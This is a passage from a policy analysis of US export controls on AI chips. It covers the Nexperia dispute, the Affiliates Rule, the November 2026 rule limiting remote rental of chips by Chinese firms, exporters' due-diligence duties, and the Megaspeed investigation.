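US officials had warned the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to qualify for an exemption, according to the Amsterdam court's ruling. At the end of September the government took powers over the company, and in October the Dutch authorities suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed the shareholder's voting rights under independent administration. According to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026), the government wanted to prevent Nexperia from shifting operations to China.

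On October 4, China halted exports of Nexperia's finished chips, Jacobs reports in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), and carmakers were soon short of parts. China eased the halt in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its own order, but the court's measures remained in place.

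The Chinese subsidiary then declared itself independent, and the European headquarters stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, because the subsidiary had not paid. In March 2026 the Chinese side announced that it had begun producing chips independently, using 12-inch wafers. In May, Wingtech sued in a Chinese court for 8 billion yuan, about €1 billion, under China's law against foreign sanctions. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia sued Wingtech and three other defendants in Amsterdam for $2 billion. Wingtech rejects the allegations, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (Global Times, 2026). *Nexperia parent company risks (reputational) damage* (IO+, 2026) reports that Wingtech's auditor would not approve its accounts. By mid-November Wingtech's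 shares had fallen more than 70 percent in the year, according to *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (Yicai Global, 2026).

The Affiliates Rule did not cause all of this. The Dutch government had its own worries about how Zhang ran the company, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court found valid grounds to doubt that it had been properly managed. The rule had not yet cut off Nexperia's Dutch operations either, because a temporary BIS license allowed shipments to affiliates in allied countries for about 60 days. But the prospect of the rule added pressure. Some US officials may regard the result as a success, since a listed Chinese company lost control of a European chipmaker. The harm fell mainly on carmakers and Nexperia's staff, and China ended up with a chipmaker that depends less on Nexperia's European half.

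Nexperia also shows a weakness in basing the rule on share ownership. Wingtech still owns the company but cannot vote its shares, and Nexperia's managers are suing Wingtech. When the rule returns, it will cover Nexperia even though the listed parent does not control it. The temporary license expired in December 2025, so suppliers will then need licenses to sell to Nexperia unless BIS issues another temporary license or changes Wingtech's entry to exclude the company.

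### What each test misses

The Affiliates Rule and the headquarters test overlap less than they seem to. The table covers buyers in Japan, where the destination alone does not trigger a license requirement, in cases where no other control applies.

| Buyer in Japan | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of an unlisted AI developer in Shanghai, buying advanced AI chips | License needed | No license needed |
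| Subsidiary of a listed company in Singapore, buying advanced AI chips | No license needed | License needed |
| Firm in which two listed Chinese companies hold 30 and 20 percent, buying advanced AI chips | Probably no license needed | License needed |
| Subsidiary of a listed Chinese company, buying ordinary processors | No license needed | License needed, if the listing covers them |
| Firm that a listed Chinese company controls with 40 percent, buying advanced AI chips | Unclear | No license needed |

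The headquarters test is necessary because most Chinese companies are not on the Entity List. If BIS relied only on ownership by listed firms, a subsidiary of an unlisted developer could buy chips. The Affiliates Rule also covers subsidiaries whose listed parent is based outside the restricted countries. Without the rule, if BIS lists a Singapore company such as Megaspeed, its subsidiaries elsewhere can keep buying unless BIS names them too.

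Extending listings to subsidiaries would have its largest effect on goods that the headquarters test doesn't cover. Data centers need ordinary processors, network equipment and software besides AI chips, and Chinese chipmakers need parts for their machines. The rule would also affect some AI chip sales in China. BIS now reviews applications for the H200 case by case, but a subsidiary of a listed company would face the same license terms as its parent, usually a presumption of denial.

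### Choosing a rule for January

If BIS does nothing, the rule returns as written when the suspension ends. That would be better than going back to naming subsidiaries one at a time, which took two years in Inspur's case. Naming is still useful for companies that stay under the ownership threshold, and the Affiliates Rule still lets the committee list them. The committee should list the 49 percent holding companies, since few sales made for ordinary business reasons would stop at exactly that figure.

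Lowering the threshold, which BIS asked the public about, has drawbacks. At 25 percent, a listed company could bring a firm under restriction through a chain of three 25 percent stakes, although its real share would be 1.6 percent. Sellers would have to investigate far more passive investments, and a determined group would cut its stake to 24 percent to avoid the rule. BIS could deal with the 69.4 percent case more simply by also covering any company in which the real share of listed owners, added up across all ownership paths, reaches half. That would need no new threshold and no new information, because a seller who has traced the chain already has the percentages.

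A control test would treat Nexperia sensibly and cover the 40 percent joint venture, but BIS declined to use one because control is hard to measure. The Treasury has more room to use control because it can publish the names of companies it has found to be controlled. BIS could similarly publish the affiliates it knows the ownership rule covers, stating that the list is incomplete, and it wrote in the 2025 rule that it might. This would shift some of the work of identifying affiliates to BIS, which has better information, but it would also show companies which of their affiliates officials had missed.

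The rule's return also needs better preparation than its 2025 introduction, when BIS gave no notice and allied governments had to guess which of their companies would get an exemption. Deciding requests from large manufacturers in allied countries before January 10 would lower the risk of another Nexperia, but would not keep the rule out of trade talks. If Washington expects to suspend the rule again, it would lose less by suspending it only for affiliates of Chinese companies.

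For advanced AI chips, the stakes in January are modest. The headquarters test already applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, listed or not. The Affiliates Rule does not cover a Chinese developer that rents compute from an unrelated company, because the rule depends on ownership.

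## Controlling computing power that is rented

A Shanghai developer that rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia uses them over a network and never owns or receives them. The chips stay in a building that belongs to a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times that Chinese companies cannot bring the chips in but are free to send their data out and train a model abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with data on hard drives and rented about 300 Nvidia servers, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Asia Times cites.

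BIS had long treated this kind of arrangement as outside its rules. In January 2009 it advised that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not exporting anything, and it reaffirmed the advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In a passage that WilmerHale quotes, BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It took the same view of software that a foreigner could use on a US server but not download. The advice mattered little while most customers could have bought the machines they were renting. After October 2022, it let Chinese companies remotely use chips that nobody could ship to them without a license.

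### From Nvidia to INF Tech

The best-documented rental involves INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal traced the chips it rents in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* explains how the startup got access to them.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, the US server maker linked to Inspur. Both companies are in California, so the sale was domestic and export rules did not apply.

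Aivres then sold 32 GB200 racks, containing 2,304 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Exports to Indonesia did not yet require a license, and Indosat was not on the Entity List. Indosat bought the machines only after Aivres had found a customer, INF Tech, that had signed a contract to use them.

Indosat installed the racks in Jakarta in October 2025, and INF Tech used them from there. PC Gamer, summarizing the same investigation, reported that the servers arrived in China. This looks like a misreading, because shipping them there would have required a license, and the lawyers the Journal consulted considered the deal lawful. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, and people from the university reportedly joined the negotiations. Neither INF Tech nor Fudan was on the Entity List.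 INF Tech denies doing military research.

Nobody in this chain had to lie or set up a shell company. Aivres knew who would use the chips because it had introduced the user to the buyer, but as most lawyers then read the rules, that knowledge made no legal difference.

### Larger customers and Kimi K3

INF Tech was a small customer. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their main language models on Nvidia chips leased from operators in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarized in NDTV Profit's *Skirting US Curbs*. Operators in Singapore saw demand rise after April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. After training a model abroad, the companies would run it in China on Chinese chips.

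Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips at a Japanese provider. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

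Washington paid more attention after July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest systems. US technology shares fell, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, using others in Thailand, and distilling Anthropic's models. The Information reported that Moonshot had combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because neither had enough Blackwell chips alone, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Moonshot's engineers had to tune the network between separate data centers to make this work.

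A few days after Kratsios's post, BIS's enforcement staff began a review, separately listing the countries where black markets move chips into China and those where Chinese firms use chips remotely. The second list was odd for enforcement officers to compile because remote access was not then illegal, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. The Commerce Department had also shelved its own draft rules, including one to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

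The Remote Access Rule followed in November. In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS therefore has to license and enforce under a rule that other parts of the government wrote. WilmerHale takes the press release's wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

### Section 744.24

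The new control, in section 744.24 of the regulations, requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips to any foreign country if the seller knows they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered or have an ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS still regulates the movement of chips, and the rental is the use that triggers the license requirement.

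An operator cannot get under the limit by splitting one customer's chips between two of its buildings. BIS adds up the compute at "linked data centers", meaning sites joined by networks so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A digital link is enough for sites to count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest.

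The license requirement continues after the sale. If a data center bought its chips to serve local banks and later starts renting them to a Chinese developer above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, which needs a license. Whichever company has the chips must get the license, even if it had no part in importing them. Sellers that ship without a license have to warn their customers about this. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for data centers that US companies run abroad, so an American cloud provider in Malaysia needs a license on the same terms as a Malaysian one.

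Hiring a contractor to rent the chips or building them into a foreign product does not avoid the rule. Export rules usually exempt foreign-made goods with only a small share of controlled US parts, but BIS has removed that exemption for goods containing these chips.

The exemption for recommender systems covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the seller has to report the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could rent chips to decide which video a viewer sees next. It would lose the exemption if it used the same chips to train a chatbot at night, or if the system wrote captions for the videos, because tools that generate new content do not qualify. A provider would struggle to tell these uses apart from outside, since they all look like arithmetic on the same machines.

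Data centers that already serve restricted companies above the limit "face future export restrictions" if they continue past the February 2027 deadline without a license. This threatens their next order of chips, so its force depends on whether the operator needs more. A growing company needs new chips every year or two and will probably apply for a license. One with a single Chinese customer on a seven-year contract and no plans to expand might prefer to finish the contract without one. Lenders have already reacted. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that bankers were reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, would use to serve ByteDance. The Jakarta Post's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, though the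 new country licenses may be the reason instead.

BIS reviews applications case by case and expects about a hundred more a year, but it has not published the factors it will weigh, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. This leaves renting in a better legal position than buying. Officials start from a presumption of denial if a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary applies to buy 1,000 B200s, but they decide case by case if an independent data center next door applies to buy the same chips and rent them to the same company.

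Section 744.24 does not cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese firm can still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. Tan thinks Chinese companies have probably used US data centers less than those elsewhere because US authorities can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. This may change now that renting chips outside the United States is harder. Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times say Chinese firms are already looking at data centers in the United States and Europe, through local entities without obvious ties to China.

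The same November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS deleted the worldwide license requirement and its accompanying permissions, including the exception for small orders and the standing approvals for data centers. According to Holland & Knight, it also deleted export category 4E091, which covered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a provision that extended US authority to some weights produced abroad. In a rental, the finished weights are the only valuable thing that goes to China, so BIS has given up the control that applied most directly to them. The practical loss is small for now because the category did not cover published models, and most leading Chinese companies publish theirs.

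### What fits under the limit

By the National Law Review's calculation, a data center exceeds the limit with 758 H100s (758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656), 334 B200s, or five GB200 racks. A data center at the limit would use about one megawatt of electricity if it needs as much per chip as the 20,000-chip cluster described earlier. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

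Running 758 H100s around the clock for 90 days gives

758 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 1,637,280 chip-hours

or about 1.6 million. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024. It used H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s but exchange data more slowly. A cluster at the limit would take about 153 days to repeat that run. If the compute needed for a given capability has since fallen sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer could now train a model as good as V3 in about 77,000 chip-hours, or a little over four days on the same cluster. The limit therefore does little to keep a Chinese company from training a model that was impressive two years ago.

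It does much more at the frontier. TPP divided by 16 gives a chip's speed on 16-bit numbers in trillions of operations per second, so on the earlier assumption that developers achieve 30 percent of peak speed,

operations = (aggregate TPP ÷ 16) × 10¹² × 0.3 × seconds

The table applies this to the known rentals. Two rows rely on guesses that the servers in Kuala Lumpur each held eight H100s and that Moonshot was looking for B200s when it asked European data centers about clusters of 8,000 or more chips.

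| Rental | Chips | Multiple of the limit | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest allowed without a license | 757 H100s | 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Engineers in Kuala Lumpur | about 2,400 | 3 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 2,304 B200s | 7 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Moonshot's inquiry in Europe | 8,000 | 24 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent in Japan | 15,000 B200s | 45 | 7.9 × 10²⁵ |

According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Tencent's cluster could perform that many in under four months, while a cluster at the limit would need 14 years. The table also suggests that Tan underrates INF Tech's rental. Tan describes 2,300 Blackwell chips as enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may hold for the largest models, but the Jakarta racks could repeat DeepSeek's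 V3 training run in about three weeks.

The limit also applies to running models. Moonshot reportedly recommends at least 64 chips to host Kimi K3, so 757 H100s would run about 11 copies. That is enough for a business but probably not for a popular consumer service.

The weak point is that BIS separately counts the compute that each data center, or set of linked ones, provides to restricted companies. Unconnected operators measure only their own chips, so a Chinese developer that rents 757 H100s from each of ten operators appears to need no license for any of them. Together, the rentals would provide about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations every 90 days, more than INF Tech got in Jakarta. If the developer joined the ten clusters itself, as Moonshot reportedly did with two, they might count as linked. But the license requirement depends on knowledge, and no operator could see the other nine clusters.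 Much of model development doesn't need linked clusters anyway. Researchers can run separate experiments at separate sites, and a company can answer users' questions from several sites.

The opposite problem may arise inside a single building. According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access of all restricted companies there, so four unrelated Chinese startups with 200 H100s each would together exceed the limit. BIS's own summary refers to access for "an entity", in the singular, which would give each startup its own allowance. If WilmerHale is right, BIS adds up the rentals of unrelated small customers but not those of one large customer.

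Splitting rentals among operators to stay below the limit works only on a small scale. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters supply China with the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s suitable for training its most advanced models. Replacing all of that capacity would take nearly 1,600 rentals below the limit, and there are not that many suitable operators. A single determined lab could still gain a lot from ten or twenty. Section 744.24 gives BIS a partial remedy by letting it notify individual companies that they need a license for particular customers. But BIS would have to know who is splitting rentals, and no one is required to report rentals below the limit. A better rule would count the total that each ultimate parent rents from all operators, and require operators to report customers above, say, a quarter of the present limit.

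### Who uses a rented chip

Two legal disputes over the November rule both depend on whether the user of a rented chip is the operator who has it or the customer who sends it work. The rule requires treating the customer as the user, whereas BIS treated the operator as the user in its 2009 advice and found no export.

One dispute is about BIS's authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. According to WilmerHale, the rule appears to extend this authority to a service that foreign companies provide abroad. In January, BIS urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. That request will make it harder for officials to argue in November that they already had the power.

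BIS has a strong legal case for controlling new sales. When Aivres ships racks to Jakarta, they cross a border, and BIS has long required licenses for goods based on what the buyer will do with them. Tan, writing before the rule, also accepted that BIS could limit foreign rentals by attaching conditions to chip exports. The case is weaker against an operator that bought its chips lawfully in 2024 and accepts a Chinese customer in 2027, because the chips neither move nor change owners. BIS can point out that its regulations have long treated a change of end use as a transfer. The operator can reply that its use has not changed, since it rented out computing time before and still does. I expect a court to find this the hardest part of the rule to uphold.

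The other dispute is whether the 2023 headquarters test already covered data centers that restricted companies used remotely. BIS asserts that it did if such a company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it used more than half of the data center's total compute. BIS bases this on its broad reading of chips "for" such a company.

There is a respectable argument that the two positions are consistent. The 2009 advice was about the operator's service. It did not give sellers permission to ship hardware abroad knowing that a restricted company would be the main user, and BIS has always had authority over sellers' exports.

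BIS's past conduct weakens its position, though. The National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not mention rentals, and the 50 percent share comes from the introduction to the 2026 rule. For three years Chinese companies rented openly, lawyers called it legal, and BIS brought no public case on this theory. In August 2026 its enforcement staff were still listing the countries where the rentals happened. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. A company facing a penalty would have good evidence that nobody, including BIS, had read the rule this way.

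Indosat bought the racks for INF Tech, so on BIS's reading Aivres may have needed a license in 2025. That depends on what "total compute" covers, because INF Tech may have used all 32 racks and still have used less than half of the computing power Indosat runs in Jakarta. BIS has told companies that broke the requirement to disclose it, but a seller cannot tell whether it broke the requirement without knowing which machines to count.

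Nvidia seems to have prepared for this reading. In early November, before the rule came out, it reportedly told data centers to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of their capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. A percentage of capacity is a poor measure of risk, because a Chinese company could rent 49,000 chips in a data center with 100,000 and pass the older test, while a startup renting 60 chips in a data center with 100 would fail. The new limit addresses the first case.

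### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question of authority for the future by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to what BIS can control under the 2018 act. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, argues that "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The bill would let BIS write rules for cloud providers, with civil and criminal penalties, but would not itself ban any rental. The rules could cover data centers in the United States as well as abroad.

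The House passed a first version of the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on January 14, 2026. The Senate had not passed it by early December, and it will lapse unless the Senate acts before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A new version would probably go through the Senate Banking Committee, which Elizabeth Warren will chair. Senators are also considering proposals on license reviews, chip tracking and closer alignment with allies' restrictions.

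### The case for continuing to rent

Some people who accept a ban on selling chips to China still think the United States should let Chinese companies rent them. A rented chip stays in someone else's building, where the owner can watch how customers use it and cut off their access. Tan adds that an administration can impose a sudden cutoff only once, so it may do better to wait until Chinese AI looks more threatening. Restrictions also invite retaliation, as the Affiliates Rule did, and give data centers in Southeast Asia a reason to install Chinese chips. That last effect is modest for now, since Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare for export.

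Washington can monitor less of what Chinese companies do on rented chips than the argument about watching suggests. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although they could. US intelligence law gives the government access to information that US cloud providers hold about foreigners abroad, but this helps much less when a Chinese company rents from a foreign operator such as Indosat than when it rents from Microsoft. Chinese companies have mainly rented through foreign operators, and those rentals give Washington the least information.

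A cutoff would also come too late in the cases that matter most, because a developer that has trained a model can copy the weights to China, and closing its account won't get them back. Cutting off access works better against a company that uses rented chips to serve its customers, because the service stops. But Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models abroad and run them in China. Moonshot's inquiries in Europe were mainly about running models, and a license to run them would preserve far more leverage than a license to train them.

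Supporters of rental controls argue that banning a sale achieves little if the buyer can rent the same chip the next day. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters make up about a third of the compute that China can use for its most advanced models. Tan reports another argument, that Beijing has less reason to make concessions to get chips such as the H200 while its companies can use better ones in Johor. US developers also lose sales if Chinese competitors catch up using American hardware.

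The case for control is stronger, mainly because a customer who trains a model keeps it even if access is later cut off. Case-by-case review would let BIS deny large training clusters but approve rentals for running models, on condition that the operator identifies the ultimate parent, records the parent's total use and agrees to cut it off on request. The case for renting assumes that operators monitor their customers, and these conditions would require them to do so. BIS could also tighten or loosen the licenses as circumstances change, which would let it use access as leverage more than once.

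If some rentals are allowed, US data centers are the best place for them, because American authorities can inspect the records there and enforce a cutoff. A Chinese company can now rent computing power in Virginia without agreeing to inspections or cutoffs, because BIS has few tools for controlling domestic sales. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to impose these conditions.

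## Finding out who stands behind a buyer

The headquarters test, the Affiliates Rule and the limit on rentals all depend on who owns or directs a company, and officials rarely know that before a sale. BIS leaves most of the investigating to sellers. Since November 2026, sellers have also had to look into the customers of the data centers they supply.

### The checks in order

Suppose a data center company in Osaka orders 1,000 B200 chips from a server maker. Shipping the chips to Japan does not by itself require a license, so whether the order needs one depends on who is behind it.

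The server maker starts by checking every name on the order, including the freight company, against the Entity List and the government's other lists. It then has to trace the buyer's shareholders up to the ultimate parent and find out where that company is headquartered. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* advises exporters to finish this before they ship. The buyer supplies most of the evidence, which is usually a company register extract, a shareholder chart and a signed statement.

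Because the chips are going to a data center, the server maker must also obtain the operator's customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. Under a note in the Remote Access Rule, quoted in the National Law Review, those checks must cover whether anyone located or headquartered in D:5 or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The server maker needs the answers to judge whether the data center would exceed the limit of 12 million aggregate TPP for restricted companies. Resold capacity counts toward that limit, so if a customer resells capacity, the operator has to ask who buys it.

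Say the operator in Osaka sends a list of 40 customers. Thirty-eight are Japanese firms with an obvious use for the machines. A games company with a Hong Kong parent rents 50 B200s, or 1.8 million TPP, well under the limit. The last customer, the Singapore spin-off from the earlier example, wants 600 B200s, or 21.6 million TPP. On paper it has no Chinese parent, but its managers worked until recently for a Shanghai AI developer. Their history is a warning sign, or "red flag" in export law, and the server maker should not ship until it has resolved the doubt. It would want to know how the spin-off's Singaporean owner paid for the company and where the finished models will go.

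If the answers are convincing, the server maker keeps them on file and ships the order. Export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. The server maker must also tell the operator to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers, and to get BIS's permission before any later change that takes it over the limit, according to the National Law Review (2026). If the answers are not convincing, the server maker must refuse the order or apply for a license.

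The operator must also check its customers, because it needs a license itself if it exceeds the limit. Chinese buyers of the H200 have a similar duty. BIS's January 2026 license terms in the Federal Register require them to screen their remote users and keep out unauthorized ones.

BIS automatically receives the results of only some of these checks. In the five countries where sales have required a license since November, sellers who use the exemption for US-headquartered buyers must report the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, quantity, TPP and date each month. Sales to other buyers there need a license, so BIS learns about those buyers too. Nobody has to send BIS the ownership chart for the order from Osaka unless BIS asks for it.

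Ownership chains that lead into China are especially hard to follow. A letter from Senator Rick Scott's office (2025) to the US securities regulator quotes a witness who told Congress that companies "can't even do due diligence" there before a deal, for fear of breaking Chinese law. Even a careful seller that traces a buyer through several other countries may therefore be unable to identify an owner in China.

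### What counts as knowledge

The headquarters test and the data center rule apply when a seller has "knowledge" of the relevant fact, meaning the seller is certain of it or aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

This standard favors sellers that keep good records of their due diligence. In 2024, after Reuters found Nvidia chips in Chinese tenders, Daniel Gerkin, an export lawyer at Kirkland & Ellis, said in The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* that the government would presumably find it hard to bring a case against a manufacturer that had done enough due diligence. A seller that asked few questions could also benefit, since it was difficult to prove that it had avoided the answers on purpose.

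Under the November rule, if a data center operator refuses or is unable to provide enough information, BIS treats this as "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the seller resolves it before going ahead. BIS no longer has to prove what the seller knew, only that the operator did not provide enough information and the seller shipped anyway. The seller then has to explain how it resolved the red flag.

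An operator's refusal to answer is weaker evidence than this presumption implies. Suppose ten of 100 data centers serve restricted companies above the limit. Six of those ten refuse to answer, and nine of the other 90 also refuse because of confidentiality clauses or privacy law. Of the 15 that refuse, six are over the limit, or 40 percent. That is four times the rate among all 100, but it is not a high probability.

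The presumption makes more sense as an incentive. Only the operator knows who its customers are. Without the presumption, an operator with Chinese tenants would gain by staying silent, and so would a seller who would prefer not to know about them. An innocent operator can clear itself by answering. The rule is harsh on operators whose contracts forbid them to name customers, but they can rewrite those contracts, and have a strong reason to if they want more chips.

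None of this helps when the buyer does answer and its documents are in order.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia within about two years. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, part of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* traces its history through Singapore's company records. In March 2023 it took its present name and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, Megaspeed's managing director until that November. Ownership then passed to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore firm. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the sole director of both Swiftdata and Megaspeed.

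The sale to Swiftdata took place on November 10, 2023, and Nvidia certified Megaspeed as an official cloud partner four days later, according to *Nvidia Executives Face Senate Scrutiny Over Megaspeed Chip Sales*, on the aggregator HeadTopics. BIS had published the headquarters test in October, and it took effect a week after the sale, so anyone in the chip trade could have known that week how useful a Singapore parent would be. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but it was a good reason to ask who owned Swiftdata.

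Nvidia did look into Megaspeed's ownership. In 2025 it told The New York Times that Megaspeed was wholly owned and run by a company headquartered outside China, with no Chinese shareholders, according to *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia* in the Vietnamese outlet Znews. That statement addresses the headquarters test and may be accurate, but it does not identify the people behind Swiftdata.

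The purchases began in mid-2024, after Alibaba had made a payment under a service agreement, according to HeadTopics. *MegaSpeed*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, also names Alibaba as the primary customer. Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Znews reports that most of it came through the US arm of a Chinese company that Washington had penalized for supplying the military. That description fits Aivres. Renting the chips to Alibaba was lawful as most lawyers then read the rules, but the investigators suspect that chips were sent to China, which was illegal.

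US officials visited the data center of Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, in September 2024 and found some of the chips still boxed, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* describes a nearly empty office in Singapore and a Malaysian storefront without engineers. According to the government statement in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list in June.

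The list did not stop the supply. Between October 2025 and February 2026, more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to shipping records described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Most of it was listed as containing Blackwell chips. Nvidia has not explained this. The servers may have come from other companies that build and resell them, and a private list at Nvidia doesn't bind those companies.

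The official investigation also slowed down. People familiar with it told Bloomberg that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, in late summer 2025 to ask about the case. In the following weeks, BIS staff needed Kessler's approval to contact Nvidia, and late in the year the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. It is unclear whether Teter made any request. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

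Singapore separately investigated possible false declarations about server purchases. Its authorities concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed such an offense, but they gave her a stern warning and barred her from the country after police judged that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

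In November 2026 Bloomberg found Blackwell equipment at a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The company Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a GB300 rack there as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan, and the lender's filings gave the rack's serial number. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that another company, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips. Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed as an ordinary business partner. In 2024 Megaspeed used a picture of the Shanghai project when it described its largest data center to investors. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reports that Alice Huang controls the Tokyo firm that owns 83.3 percent of Kezhan.

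These links are suggestive, but Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent equipment to the site. The listed hardware is also a tiny part of what Megaspeed bought. LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the agency's reporting, mentions a much larger discrepancy of about 50,000 chips between the shipments to Megaspeed and what Nvidia had told US authorities. At the $40,000 a chip assumed earlier, that would be about $2 billion, or more than 40 percent of Megaspeed's imports. The gap could have an innocent cause, though, and it doesn't show where any chip went.

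| Check | What Megaspeed's documents and Nvidia's visits supported | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Registered office in Singapore | Whether anyone ran the business from there |
| Ultimate parent | Swiftdata, also in Singapore | Who owns Swiftdata |
| Customers | Commitments from Alibaba | Whether Megaspeed bought on Alibaba's behalf |
| Location of the chips | No evidence of diversion at the sites Nvidia visited | The gap of about 50,000 chips |

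On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List: Swiftdata, Megaspeed (Thailand), three Malaysian subsidiaries including Speedmatrix, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned Singapore company that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. Megaspeed has also had a company in Indonesia, which isn't listed. That company needs a license for advanced AI chips because of its location, but until the Affiliates Rule returns, Megaspeed's listing doesn't prevent it from buying ordinary processors.

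BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies could divert chips, which is all a listing requires. The listing is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Chris McGuire, the former US official, pointed out that the entry lacks the usual footnote extending it to foreign-made goods, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS replied that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever it was made. That is probably right, since the foreign direct product rule already covers such chips worldwide, but the missing footnote could still matter for other foreign-made equipment.

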